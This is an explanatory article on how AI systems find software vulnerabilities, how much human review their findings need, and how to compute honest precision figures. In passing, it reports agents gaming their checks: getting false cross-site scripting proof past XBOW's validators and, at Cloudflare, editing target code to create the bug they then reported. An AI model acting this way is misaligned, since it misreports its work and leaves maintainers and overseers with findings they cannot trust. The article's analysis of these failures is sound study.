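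People chose projects that the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund had already supported: ImageMagick, Netty, AutoGPT, Caddy, Express and FastMCP. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code, and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers from Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked by hand that the problems were real and worked out specific fixes before anyone wrote to the maintainers, according to 商傳媒.

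About 1% of the raw findings became reports (99 of 9,791). Centrum.cz attributes the drop to the removal of duplicates, automatic sorting and the specialists' review together, so these totals don't show how many findings people rejected. If the first two steps left 120 candidates, the specialists rejected 21 (18%), but if 1,000 remained, they rejected 901 (90%).

Manual checks in the pilot took about two days per project. Even if all seven researchers worked eight hours on both days for each of the six projects, they had 672 hours, or about four minutes for each of the 9,791 raw findings. The ImageMagick maintainer needed at least half an hour just to read and understand a report. At that speed, the researchers would have had time for about 1,340 findings, so the earlier steps probably removed most of the rest.

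By 15 November maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported vulnerabilities, and 14 of those fixes had reached users in an official release. The maintainers may still have been working on the other 44 or may not have looked at them yet, so these do not count as rejections.

The pilot's reviewers kept bad candidates away from the maintainers and sent a proposed fix with each report. The model can be credited with flagging the possible flaws that led to the 99 reports, but the finished reports are the joint work of the model and the researchers.

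### Patch the Planet

OpenAI launched a similar effort, called Patch the Planet, in June 2026 under Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, as Moon reported in *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (2026). OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits.

Security engineers in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme have to check all model output by hand, according to OpenNET's Russian report on the launch, *OpenAI запустила инициативу Patch the Planet для поиска и исправления уязвимостей*. They also help maintainers prepare fixes, add them to the code and set up better tests. The programme began with 19 projects, including curl, Python and Go. Trail of Bits assigned full-time staff to these projects and gave them access to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and its GPT-5.5-Cyber model.

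This arrangement makes it harder to separate human work from machine work than in the pilot. An engineer who works full-time on one project with an AI agent may choose which files to examine, notice something odd in the output and ask the agent to look again. She has then taken part in the search, so "manually reviewed" would be true but would understate her contribution.

Trail of Bits' public tally, *Issues found*, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported in 70 codebases. Of these, 1,357 are listed as "reported + confirmed", 213 have a proposed fix awaiting a decision and 466 have a fix that the project has adopted.

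The figure of 1,357 for "Reported + confirmed" seems to cover every report without a fix, whether or not anyone has confirmed it, so it doesn't show that maintainers confirmed two thirds of the reports. The three smaller figures add up to exactly 2,036, so each report is counted in only one of them. That total includes reports closed during triage, which have no separate figure.

The safest figure is 466, or 23% of the total, because an adopted fix shows that the project considered the change worthwhile. It does not show that each bug was a vulnerability, and the page refers only to "potential bugs". The tally covers only filed reports, so it does not show what share of candidates the engineers rejected before filing.

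### curl: better reports, more work

Patch the Planet assigned engineers to curl, but the project's maintainers still have to check the reports that many other people send themselves. At first the main problem was *AI slop*, worthless text that people generate with AI and submit without checking. In his slides, Stenberg describes its confident, overly polite tone, its invented functions, and the burnout from replying "This isn't real" many times a day.

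The maintainers could not assume that the sender had done even the first of the eight tasks. The bounty also gave people a reason to send reports on the chance that one would pay. Stenberg had complained of a "high load" on the security team, according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*. He ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and took curl off HackerOne.

The reports resumed, and their quality was better than before. In slides from October 2026, Stenberg calls the new situation "High-Quality Chaos". The share of slop stayed low while the volume remained high. Many reports were technically correct but described bugs instead of vulnerabilities, and several people running the same tools submitted duplicates.

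Stenberg writes that higher-quality reports take more time, and that each issue takes hours to days. A curl maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function as soon as she has looked for the function. If the report describes a real mistake, she has to decide whether an attacker can reach the code and whether the curl project ever promised to prevent the result, which only somebody who knows the project well can do.

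The workload became so heavy that curl stopped accepting security reports in July 2026 to give its maintainers a rest, according to Centrum.cz. It resumed on 3 August.

Stenberg tracks the share of reports that are slop, the share that are bugs but not vulnerabilities, the share that are confirmed vulnerabilities, and the combined share that are either a vulnerability or a bug. These categories are worth copying in other published figures, because the rate of confirmed vulnerabilities alone does not separate useful bug reports from made-up ones.

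Stenberg also quotes an estimate by the security company Contrast Security of what it costs a firm to scan its own code and review the findings. An AI scan of a program with 1.8 million lines cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, the labour to review them would cost $128,000, or roughly $36 per finding, compared with nine cents per finding for the scan. The estimate depends on the assumed half hour, which is short compared with what curl's maintainers need. If the submitter does not do this work, the recipient has to, mostly with volunteers' time, according to Alpha-Omega's guide for maintainers, *Handling Your First GHSA*.

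### OpenSSL: one CVE from every ten reports

In 2025 OpenSSL received about nine separate reports and enquiries a month at its security address. By August 2026 it was receiving as many as 70 a month. Over 12 months the project received just over 400 vulnerability reports, 43 of which led to a published CVE record. Someone still had to read, understand and answer the others, and reproduce the reported flaw where possible.

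The figure of 70 a month includes enquiries, so it is not directly comparable with the 400 reports. Those 400 reports average about 33 a month over the year, which is consistent with the monthly number rising steeply during that time.

The "one in ten" figure is also not an acceptance rate. Several people may report the same flaw, which then gets only one CVE record. Some reports may have led to fixes for ordinary bugs, and OpenSSL may not yet have decided on the latest reports. The figure also doesn't mean that 90% of the reports were nonsense, because OpenSSL's list of possible outcomes includes issues it already understands and issues that are technically correct but have little practical effect.

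The increase extends well beyond these two projects. Private vulnerability reports on GitHub rose from a few hundred a week in January 2026 to more than 3,000 a week through most of May, according to Help Net Security. In response, GitHub has limited how many reports a user can send and introduced structured forms, partly so that maintainers can automate some of their triage, Stöckli said.

### Why an inbox does not measure an AI system

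curl's and OpenSSL's figures don't measure how AI systems perform without reviewers. Nobody outside the two projects screens everything they receive, but the reports come from many people using many tools, and some of those people screen carefully. curl receives reports from Patch the Planet's engineers as well as from strangers, and it has received 45 from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Some reports may not involve AI at all.

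Suppose a project receives ten reports from a company that screens its findings, and nine are real. It also receives 90 unchecked reports from people using an old model, and one of those is real. The project confirms 10% of the total, which describes neither the company's system nor the old model. If the people using the old model stop sending reports the following month, the rate rises to 90% although neither system has improved.

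Something like this may have happened at curl. The bounty ended in February 2026, which removed the financial reason to send unchecked reports. That spring, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected researchers access to much stronger models. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Infosecurity Magazine that better models caused the shift from poor reports to an excess of relevant ones. He was speaking about open-source maintainers in general, most of whom had not just ended a bounty, so the models probably explain much of the improvement. But curl's figures cannot separate the effect of the models from the effect of ending the bounty, or show how many of the better reports a person had checked before sending them.

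## Automatic checks and what they leave for people

Software can test whether a candidate vulnerability is real before a person reviews it. Developers use tests with a definite outcome, a second model prompted to refute the finding, or both in sequence.

Whether a program or a person discards the bad candidates matters to a claim of autonomy. Suppose a system outputs 1,000 candidates and a script rejects 900 of them. The system has removed its own mistakes, so the claim holds. If an employee rejects the same 900, the system needed her help, even though the remaining 100 are identical. An announcement should therefore give separate counts of the candidates rejected by programs and by people.

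An automatic check can also depend on human work that an announcement leaves out, such as preparing the test or deciding in advance what counts as a breach.

### Tests with a definite outcome

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor at New York University and a researcher at XBOW, explained XBOW's validators in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The AI agent must provide evidence of the flaw, and ordinary, non-AI code then checks that evidence.

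One example is *cross-site scripting*, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in a website visitor's browser. The agent supplies a web address, and the validator opens it in an automated browser to check that a particular message window appears and comes from the target site.

XBOW also uses *canaries*, long random strings placed where no attacker should be able to read them, such as a protected file or an internal database. If the agent returns one, it has almost certainly gained access, because nobody could guess the string.

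In C and C++ programs, a memory checker such as AddressSanitizer reports when the code reads or writes memory it shouldn't. If a test input triggers a report, the bug exists, but someone still has to find out whether an attacker could supply that input.

Letting the agent run commands is not enough to verify its findings. In one of Dolan-Gavitt's examples, an agent tried to confirm a flaw by reading the target's password file. A quoting mistake in its command made it read its own machine's password file instead, and it treated this as success.

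The tests can have loopholes too. Dolan-Gavitt's slides describe three cases in which a model got false proof of cross-site scripting past a validator, although an XBOW employee had written on Hacker News that a language model cannot fake executable proof. The employee posted as moyix, the username on Dolan-Gavitt's opening slide. In the first case, the validator did not check what kind of address it was opening, and the agent supplied one that contained the script itself. In the second, XBOW had switched off a browser protection that keeps websites apart, which let the agent rewrite the browser's history. In the third, the validator accepted a message in the browser's log as evidence.

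Someone at XBOW presumably noticed these cases by looking at findings that had passed the automatic checks, so even a company with excellent tests has reason to keep inspecting a sample by hand.

Making a test stricter also makes it reject more real flaws. For example, to prove that an attacker can read files on a server, XBOW could ask for one request that returns a well-known file, but that is fairly easy to fake. A script that returns any file by name is much harder to fake, but requiring one would reject a real flaw that exposes only some files.

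It is also unclear how many of XBOW's HackerOne reports went through this kind of test. Dolan-Gavitt concluded that language models "cannot (yet) be trusted to validate their own findings", but XBOW's announcement says its validators sometimes use a language model.

### Flaws that need a human decision

The missing ownership check in the invoicing program belongs to a class of vulnerabilities that Dolan-Gavitt calls inherently difficult to validate automatically, because a script cannot determine by itself which users should have access to which invoices.

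PC Gamer's *An AI holds the top slot in a leaderboard that ranks people* reports a similar example that XBOW's founder, de Moor, gave Bloomberg: the system has to be told that prescriptions on a medical website are private.

A person can specify what should be private before the search begins. In a test of Redmine, a project management program, XBOW's staff placed canaries by hand in areas that an ordinary user should not be able to read. The agent then found a way around the permissions. The check could be conclusive only because a person had already decided what was private. Asking only whether anyone reviewed the finding afterwards would miss this contribution.

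Canaries work mainly for flaws that reveal information. They would not help with a flaw that lets a customer use the same discount code twice, because the customer doesn't read anything secret. Someone has to realise that each code is supposed to work only once, then write a separate test for that rule.

Even when an agent returns the canary, the program may be working as intended. Dolan-Gavitt notes that many programs for home storage devices deliberately let their users read every file on the device, so an agent can return the canary without finding a vulnerability.

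These limits affect which flaws companies report. XBOW tested programs from Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software, and reported 174 vulnerabilities. Of these, 46% were reflected cross-site scripting, in which a malicious script arrives through a link the victim opens. Most of the others also belonged to technical classes, such as flaws that let an attacker read files or redirect visitors to another site.

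A public record built from these reports will contain many flaws that programs can confirm and few that require an understanding of the business, regardless of which flaws the software has. This does not show that AI systems can find only the first kind, because XBOW had told its agent to look for a few classes that it could test automatically, and cross-site scripting is common anyway.

Sending the reports also remained a bottleneck. XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 other issues. Dolan-Gavitt said finding the maintainers and sending them reports had turned out to be the hardest part to automate.

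### How good a check has to be

Vulnerabilities are rare compared with the places where a system might suspect one, so even an accurate check can leave a list of mostly false findings. Dolan-Gavitt compared this to a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives.

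Suppose an AI system outputs 1,000 candidates, 50 of which are real vulnerabilities. An automatic check passes 90% of the real ones, or 45. The table shows how the resulting list changes with the share of the 950 false candidates that also pass.

| False candidates that pass | Real ones left | False ones left, on average | Share of the list that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no check) | 50 | 950 | 5% |
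| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 1% | 45 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 0.1% | 45 | 0.95 | 98% |

In general, if *r* is the share of candidates that are real, *s* the share of real ones that pass and *f* the share of false ones that pass, the share of the remaining list that is real is

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

A check that lets through 5% of the false candidates leaves reviewers about 93 candidates to examine instead of 1,000, but they still have to reject half of them. If the check lets through only 0.1%, they would find about one false candidate in the whole list, and a claim that the review was a formality becomes much more believable. In both cases, the check also rejects five real vulnerabilities, which no reviewer will see.

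Developers of older bug-finding tools had a stricter standard than 49%. *Everyone insane or what?* (mb and pm215, 2026), an exchange between two readers of the Linux news site LWN, cites an article by the makers of Coverity, a program that searches code for bugs. The makers aimed for less than 20% false positives and regarded anything above 30% as definitely bad.

The result depends on the candidates as well as the check. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates are real, the check that passes 5% of false ones leaves a list that is 95% real. A company can therefore use the same system and get an impressive result on code full of flaws but a poor one on well-maintained code.

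A low error rate matters more when an agent makes repeated attempts. XBOW attacked each Docker Hub program 100 times for each group of flaws it was looking for. The talk abstract in Thinkst's *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025) says that the agent can make any number of attempts without creating more review work for people. Suppose that each attempt on a flawless program has a 0.1% chance of producing a false finding that passes the check. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one such finding is 9.5%, so reviewers would have false findings to examine in about 95 of every 1,000 flawless programs. The abstract's claim is realistic if the check uses a canary that nobody can guess, but not if the test has even a small loophole.

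### What de Moor's 0 to 10% might mean

CyberScoop reported that de Moor's false-positive rate was 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw. It did not report at which stage he measured the rate or how many findings it covered, which makes the rate harder to interpret.

He probably meant the agent's output after the validators had checked it. If he meant the output before those checks, at least 90% of the agent's first claims were correct, which is hard to reconcile with Dolan-Gavitt's warning that asking a language model whether a vulnerability is real gives very high false-positive rates. De Moor stressed that every bug XBOW reported to HackerOne had been validated, but this could mean by the validators, the staff or both, so the figure may also reflect human screening.

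"False-positive rate" is also ambiguous. In statistics, it usually means the share of false candidates that pass a test. If 10% of the 950 false candidates in the example pass, the list contains 95 false candidates and 45 real ones, so only 32% of it is real. De Moor may instead have meant the share of the finished list that is false, in which case a 10% rate means that 90% of the list is real.

Working out an overall false-positive rate from the range also requires the number of findings of each type. If XBOW had 900 findings of a type with no false positives and 100 of a type with a 10% false-positive rate, the overall rate would be 1%. If it had 100 of the first type and 900 of the second, the overall rate would be 9%.

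Dolan-Gavitt's slides offer one explanation for the range, despite the "zero" in his title. He writes that XBOW can't plant a canary on a stranger's server, so some bug bounty validators, including those for database attacks and for reading files, have to rely on rules of thumb and produce "somewhat higher" false positives. A buyer or journalist who hears "0 to 10%" should ask how many findings of each type there were before the validators ran, after they ran, and after staff review.

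### A second model as judge

Definite tests do not cover every flaw, so some developers have a second model judge the findings. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, explains in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did so because a model asked to find bugs reports some whether or not the code contains any. The model's findings are also full of words such as "potentially", and there were more false positives in programs written in languages such as C and C++, which give programmers direct control of memory.

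Cloudflare therefore added an agent with a different prompt and model. This agent could try to disprove findings but could not report its own. The company says this works far better than telling one agent to be careful, but gives no figure for the improvement.

Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the resulting chain in more detail. A *harness* is the software that gives models their tasks and passes results from one to the next.

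1. Some agents study the code, and others search it for particular kinds of attack. Before an agent can submit a finding, it has to state who the attacker is and which protection the attack would break.
2. Ordinary code checks that the files named in the finding exist and that the proposed test and repair are readable as code.
3. A separate agent tries to disprove the finding. Without a working test, Cloudflare treats the finding as fake.
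4. In a second system, a different model removes duplicates and judges whether an outsider could reach the flaw in Cloudflare's live services.
5. An agent prepares a fix, and a person has to review it before it goes into the code.

The test in the third step has to run on the original code, because agents had sometimes edited the program to make their attack work and then reported the bug they had created.

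By June 2026 the first system had produced 20,799 candidates, of which about 12,057 (58%) survived. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. The second system removed 5,442 duplicates and another 1,154 that concerned the wrong code or carried little risk, leaving 7,245 for Cloudflare's engineers.

The checks clearly saved people a lot of reading. Cloudflare does not report how many of the 7,245 its engineers confirmed, so the figures do not show how often the checks were right. The removed candidates included duplicates and plausible findings that somebody still had to reproduce by hand, so not all of them were false.

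The share of candidates rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%. Cloudflare attributes the fall to better background information for the searching agents, which would mean they made fewer mistakes. A more lenient judge would produce the same fall, and only an independent check of some accepted and rejected findings could distinguish between the two explanations.

Cloudflare does not claim to know how many real bugs its system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a large program. Repeated runs keep finding new bugs.

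People also help while the system is running. When an agent lacks something, such as a particular operating system to confirm a flaw on, it adds a request to a "wishlist". The system can meet some requests itself. For the rest, a person provides what was missing and the system repeats the task. Agents had written to the list 25,472 times across 128 code repositories. The total does not show how many requests people answered, but a company that describes such a system as running without human input should report that number.

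### MDASH and the 21 planted flaws

MDASH, the Microsoft system behind the pilot that reduced 9,791 raw findings to 99 reports, also combines model judges with tests that give a definite result. According to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, it uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. One group of agents searches the code, and another argues for and against each finding. The system then merges duplicates and, if the type of bug allows it, runs the program with an input that triggers the flaw. A memory checker can confirm the result.

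MDASH treats a finding as more credible if one model flags a flaw and another cannot refute it. This is decent evidence when the second model is strong, but a weak model may have missed a valid objection. Microsoft uses smaller, cheaper models for many of these arguments, along with a separate leading model for an independent opinion.

Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a sample program it uses in job interviews for security researchers. The company had planted 21 vulnerabilities in the program. MDASH found all 21 and reported no false positives "in this run". StorageDrive has never been public, so the models probably had not seen the answers in training.

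This is good evidence that MDASH can recognise several difficult kinds of flaw in unfamiliar code. It is much weaker evidence about the false positives that people would have to remove from its results on live code.

First, the sample is small. A system that finds 90% of such flaws would still find all 21 in about one run in nine (0.9²¹ ≈ 11%). A system that averages one false positive for every ten programs of this size would usually produce none in a single run, but it would produce about 100 on a code base 1,000 times as large.

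An interview exercise has to contain enough vulnerabilities for a candidate to find in limited time, whereas well-reviewed code may contain very few among many passages that look suspicious. The filter calculation shows how quickly the proportion of false alarms in a list rises as real flaws become scarcer. Microsoft also knew which flaws it had planted, so nobody had to ask a maintainer whether the behaviour was intentional.

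In two further tests on old versions of Windows components, MDASH rediscovered 96% of 28 known vulnerabilities in one component and all seven in another. Microsoft cautions that these retrospective results cover a limited number of cases and do not predict how many future bugs the system will find. They also don't show how many false candidates it outputs. For the first component, specialists had written an extension that builds suitable test files, so part of that success came from their knowledge of Windows.

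MDASH scored 88.45% in May 2026 and later 96.55% on CyberGym, a public collection of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Deploys Codename MDASH AI Scanning for Government*. For the May result, the system received a description of each vulnerability and had to reproduce it. That result is useful for judging the proving stage, but the system did not have to decide whether a vulnerability existed.

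MDASH has also been used on live code. Microsoft says it "helped researchers find" 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows, but does not state how many candidates those researchers rejected. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes Microsoft researchers using MDASH on the core of the Linux operating system, which led to 59 bug reports, 33 CVE numbers and 38 adopted fixes. These results are substantial, but like the Windows figure, they cover only final outcomes.

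Companies testing MDASH also use other checks. The software company Tanium, for example, ran it on its own products, then put the findings through further automatic tests and a review by human experts before passing the confirmed ones to its developers.

### Elastic's agent for incoming reports

Recipients of vulnerability reports have begun to automate their work too. Elastic, a maker of search and security software, received more than 1,390 bug bounty reports in the first half of 2026. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI agent that assesses each of these reports for about $2, a task that usually takes an engineer 30 to 60 minutes.

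The agent first works through a fixed set of questions, such as who could carry out the attack and what access that person already has. A second review has to assess the report independently before it receives the first analysis. If the report looks promising, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary computer. An engineer then makes the final decision.

The $2 therefore does not replace the engineer's whole cost. Elastic says that she can now decide in minutes, but gives no average.

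The agent agreed with past decisions by Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 reports. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how many of the 764 the engineers had accepted. The agent rejects roughly 70% of reports at the first stage. If the engineers had also rejected 70%, a program that rejected every report would have agreed with them 70% of the time.

On an earlier sample of 300 reports, the agent's accuracy rose from 75% to 84% after five rounds of adjustments, and its precision rose from 52% to 68%. Even then, engineers had rejected almost a third of the reports the agent would have accepted.

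The remaining 15% of the 764 reports is about 115. Some may be false alarms that the agent accepted, which would waste an engineer's time. Others may be real vulnerabilities that it rejected, which could leave customers exposed. Elastic does not say how many were of each kind, but it writes that the disagreements tend to involve flaws that are exploitable only with particular settings. Engineers also make mistakes, so the agent may have been right in some cases.

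Elastic writes that the agent handles most reports while "the remaining 15%" go straight to people, but the agent cannot identify in advance which reports an engineer would judge differently. The system does hold a report for a person if its two reviews fundamentally disagree. In testing, the second review caught errors in roughly 15% of cases, which is a separate figure from the 15% of reports that Elastic says go to people. If both reviews make the same mistake, the engineer receives a wrong recommendation with no warning.

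An engineer may still catch the agent's mistake, but Elastic is too optimistic in concluding that the agent's accuracy therefore affects efficiency and not safety. Elastic itself says in its post that the way a report is framed is the biggest source of wrong decisions, by people as well as AI. An engineer who reads a confident, well-argued rejection before the original report could be misled by that framing.

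The agent may also fall short of the 85% on new reports. Elastic tuned its rules on its full history of more than 3,300 reports, and the 764 seem to come from that history. HackerOne's AI now filters the reports first, so the agent gets a different mix than in the old data. Elastic says the agent's performance on new reports is "the number that matters" and that it is still collecting the figures.

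### Do both models make the same mistakes?

Elastic uses Claude for both the analysis and the second review. The reviewer isn't shown the first analysis, so it can't copy the conclusion, but two runs of the same model may still misinterpret the same line of code. Cloudflare uses different models for discovery and for its second round of checks, partly to avoid this.

A second model judge removes fewer false candidates the more it shares the first judge's mistakes, and none if it shares them all. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are real, and each judge passes 90% of real candidates and 5% of false ones. If their mistakes are independent, about 40 real candidates and two false ones pass both judges, so 94% of the final list is real. If the second judge instead passes half of the false candidates that the first passed, about 24 false ones remain and only 63% of the list is real.

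When Cloudflare ran different models on the same code, each found a different share of the bugs, which is some evidence that models have different strengths. This does not establish that they also make different mistakes when judging a finding, and neither Cloudflare nor Microsoft has published how often their models wrongly accept the same candidate. A company could measure this by having people check a random sample of the findings that both models accepted.

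Switching to a different model does not help if neither model has the necessary information. Some of Elastic's products send requests to other computers by design, which looks like a vulnerability to anyone who doesn't know that. The company's engineers had to write such exceptions into the agent's instructions. Cloudflare gives its second model access to internal documentation and settings for the same reason. An outsider testing someone else's website usually has access to neither, so the submitter's reviewers or the recipient often have to work out what the owner intended.

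## Calculating how many findings were thrown away

A percentage based only on submitted reports can be correct but misleading, because it leaves out everything that people discarded or never read. A fuller account requires separate counts of the candidates the system produced, the ones people checked and the ones reviewers kept, along with the recipients' verdicts.

### Five measures of one system

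Suppose a system outputs 1,000 candidates. The company's staff check 200 of them, report the 180 they judge to be real vulnerabilities and discard the other 20. The recipients have decided on 150 of the 180 reports so far and accepted 120.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw precision | Real vulnerabilities ÷ all candidates | Unknown, because nobody has checked 800 candidates |
| Reviewed precision | Real vulnerabilities among the checked candidates ÷ candidates checked | 180 ÷ 200 = 90% |
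| Discarded share | Candidates rejected in human screening ÷ candidates screened | 20 ÷ 200 = 10% |
| Unreviewed share | Candidates nobody has checked ÷ all candidates | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| Acceptance rate | Reports accepted ÷ reports decided | 120 ÷ 150 = 80% |

The company could truthfully announce that 90% of the findings it checked were real. It could also say that recipients have accepted 67% of the reports it sent (120 of 180), or that 12% of the system's candidates have led to an accepted report (120 of 1,000). All three figures describe the same system. A press officer would probably choose 90% and a critic 12%, but neither figure shows that nobody has looked at most of the output.

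In this example, the reviewed precision and the discarded share add up to 100%. They do so only if reviewers discard all the false positives and nothing else, which was not the case at GitHub Security Lab. The lab ran its agent on more than 40 code repositories, mostly web applications with many users. GitHub reports that the model first generated 1,003 possible issues. A separate task then audited each one and marked 139 as vulnerabilities, which left 91 after the lab removed duplicates.

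People checked all 91 candidates. They rejected 20 because they could not reproduce them and 52 because the severity was low, and they kept 19. They therefore discarded 79% (72 of 91), although only 22% were false positives. Reviewed precision was 78% if all the low-severity findings count as vulnerabilities.

The lab could describe the severity of its reports as "uniformly high" because its reviewers had removed the minor findings, which made up more than half of what they checked.

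The 1,003 original suggestions were not yet the system's findings, because the lab had told the model to brainstorm at that stage and leave the auditing for later. Dividing the 19 by 1,003 would therefore give an unfairly low rate of 2%.

The discarded share also depends on how much the software removes before people start. The lab later added an automatic filter that caught roughly half of the low-severity findings. If it had removed 26 of the 52 beforehand, people would have checked 65 candidates and discarded 46, or 71%. They would have saved themselves 26 checks and still sent the same 19 reports. (In practice the filter also marked a couple of borderline findings that the lab had reported as low severity.)

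### XBOW's published outcomes

XBOW published the outcomes of its HackerOne reports in the post announcing that it ranked first in the US. The published counts add up to 1,044 reports, slightly fewer than the "nearly 1,060" it submitted.

| Outcome | Reports | Share of the 886 decided |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 | 15% |
| Triaged | 303 | 34% |
| Duplicate | 208 | 23% |
| Informative | 209 | 24% |
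| Not applicable | 36 | 4% |
| New | 33 | No verdict yet |
| Pending | 125 | No verdict yet |

The recipients had accepted 433 reports (resolved or triaged), an acceptance rate of 49%. Including duplicates raises the share to 72%. The remaining 28% were marked informative or not applicable.

The post nevertheless states that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners" as a real and actionable security issue. This is inconsistent with XBOW's own counts at the time, when 158 reports had no verdict, 209 had been closed as informative and 36 had been closed as not applicable. The statement is true only of the 433 accepted reports, or 41% of the 1,044.

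But 49% probably underestimates how often the reported flaws existed. Duplicates usually describe real flaws, and XBOW explains that many of the informative reports concerned programmes that exclude some kinds of vulnerability, such as flaws in third-party software. The share would be 96% (850 of 886) if all the duplicates and informative reports described real flaws, and 72% if all the duplicates did but none of the informative reports did. Even 72% could be slightly too high, because a report can duplicate an earlier one that was wrong.

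The right figure for accepted reports is therefore 49%. A writer discussing real flaws can use 72%, but should note that it includes duplicates and leaves out informative reports.

Most of the accepted reports had not led to a fix. XBOW says the 303 triaged reports came mostly from vulnerability disclosure programmes that acknowledged the flaw but took no further action. Recipients had resolved only 15% of the reports they had decided on.

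The severity ratings in the post are not evidence of acceptance either. According to XBOW, programme owners rated 885 vulnerabilities from the preceding 90 days, but of the 1,044 reports with a known outcome, only 591 were accepted or still open. Assuming that the 885 all came from the nearly 1,060 submissions, and counting the 16 or so reports with no listed outcome as accepted, at least 278 of the rated vulnerabilities were closed as duplicates, informative or not applicable.

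Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) use the 72% as XBOW's correctness score in *SoK*, a review of published evidence on AI and vulnerability research. They define correctness as the share of delivered results that the recipient considers correct. On their scale, XBOW's agent was "capable" and completed its task without human intervention. A person checking the results afterwards does not lower the autonomy rating, because that check is used to measure correctness.

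This works if the results reach the checker unfiltered. XBOW's security team reviewed every report before submission, so the 72% reflects the work of both the team and the system. A company could raise its correctness score by hiring stricter reviewers without lowering its autonomy rating. Lbath and colleagues also suggest that precision is a good proxy for how much human review the results still need. For XBOW, precision indicates how much review was left for the recipients after XBOW's own staff had checked the reports.

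None of these calculations gives the discarded share, because they all use data from after the staff review. XBOW's published outcomes are compatible with the team having dropped 100 candidates or 3,000. If all the dropped candidates were bad, adding 100 of them to the reports with a verdict would lower the 72% to 65% (641 of 986), and adding 3,000 would lower it to 16%.

### When people have checked only some of the candidates

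A company that has checked only part of its system's output, perhaps because it has too few reviewers, can't calculate raw precision. It can still calculate the lowest and highest possible values.

Let *N* be the number of candidates, *n* the number that people have checked and *v* the number they found to be valid. In the worst case, every unchecked candidate is false, and only the *v* valid ones are real. In the best case, all *N* − *n* unchecked candidates are real as well. Therefore

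*v*/*N* ≤ raw precision ≤ (*v* + *N* − *n*)/*N*.

If staff check 200 of 1,000 candidates and find 180 valid, the reviewed precision is 90%, but the raw precision could be anywhere from 18% (180 ÷ 1,000) to 98% (980 ÷ 1,000). The gap between the limits always equals the unreviewed share, here 80 percentage points. Readers can't narrow this range without knowing how the staff chose the 200.

Candidates that reviewers examined but could not decide on belong with the unchecked ones in this calculation. Leaving them out would make the range look narrower than it is.

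*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) is a real case where this calculation gives a very wide range. Six models searched four WordPress plugins, each of which contained a known vulnerability. With five prompts and three repetitions, the models wrote 360 reports containing over 1,600 findings. Two of the researchers searched these reports for the known vulnerability but did not check whether the other findings were real.

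The models' detection rates imply that 167 of the 360 reports contained the known flaw. If each of those reports described it once, about 10% of the findings were certainly real. Any share of the other 90% could also be real, so raw precision lies between about 10% and 100%. Neef and colleagues don't claim to have measured it. Their best detection rate, 63% for Claude Opus 4.6, is the share of attempts in which the model found the known flaw, not the share of its findings that were correct.

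A random sample narrows the range without requiring people to check everything. Suppose the company in the example draws 100 of its 800 unchecked candidates at random, and 60 turn out to be real. The usual 95% confidence interval for a sample of *m* candidates, of which a share *p* is real, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*).

With *p* = 0.6 and *m* = 100, this is 60% plus or minus about 10 points, so probably 50 to 70% of the 800 are real, or 400 to 560 vulnerabilities. Adding the 180 that the staff had already confirmed gives 580 to 740 vulnerabilities among the 1,000 candidates, a raw precision of roughly 58 to 74%. Halving the width of the interval would require a sample four times as large.

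The sample has to be random. If reviewers start with the candidates that look most convincing, they will find a higher share of valid ones than among the rest. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an AI agent tested 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports, which covered bugs in general rather than vulnerabilities specifically. In a manual review, 56% of the reports were valid, with a confidence interval of 42 to 70%, which corresponds to a sample of about 50. Among the 21 reports with the highest scores, 18 were valid, or 86%. Applying that rate to all 984 reports would give an estimate of about 840 valid reports instead of about 550.

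The reviewers' own judgements are uncertain too. In the initial review, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.31, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They later settled on a verdict for each report. A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in sampling, not for disagreement between reviewers, so it helps to know how many people judged each candidate and how often they differed.

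*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) used the same kind of agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, and reported 180 bugs to developers. Maintainers confirmed 65 (36%) as new, and another 44 were confirmed bugs that someone else had reported earlier, so 61% were confirmed in total. Of the 180, 23 (13%) were fixed. The study calls its confirmed rate a lower bound because some reports are still pending and nobody has read or reported some of the candidates.

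### Working hours per real flaw

Precision, the share of candidates that are real, determines how much review time each real vulnerability requires. If a reviewer spends time *t* on each candidate and precision is *p*, finding one real vulnerability takes *t*/*p* of review time on average.

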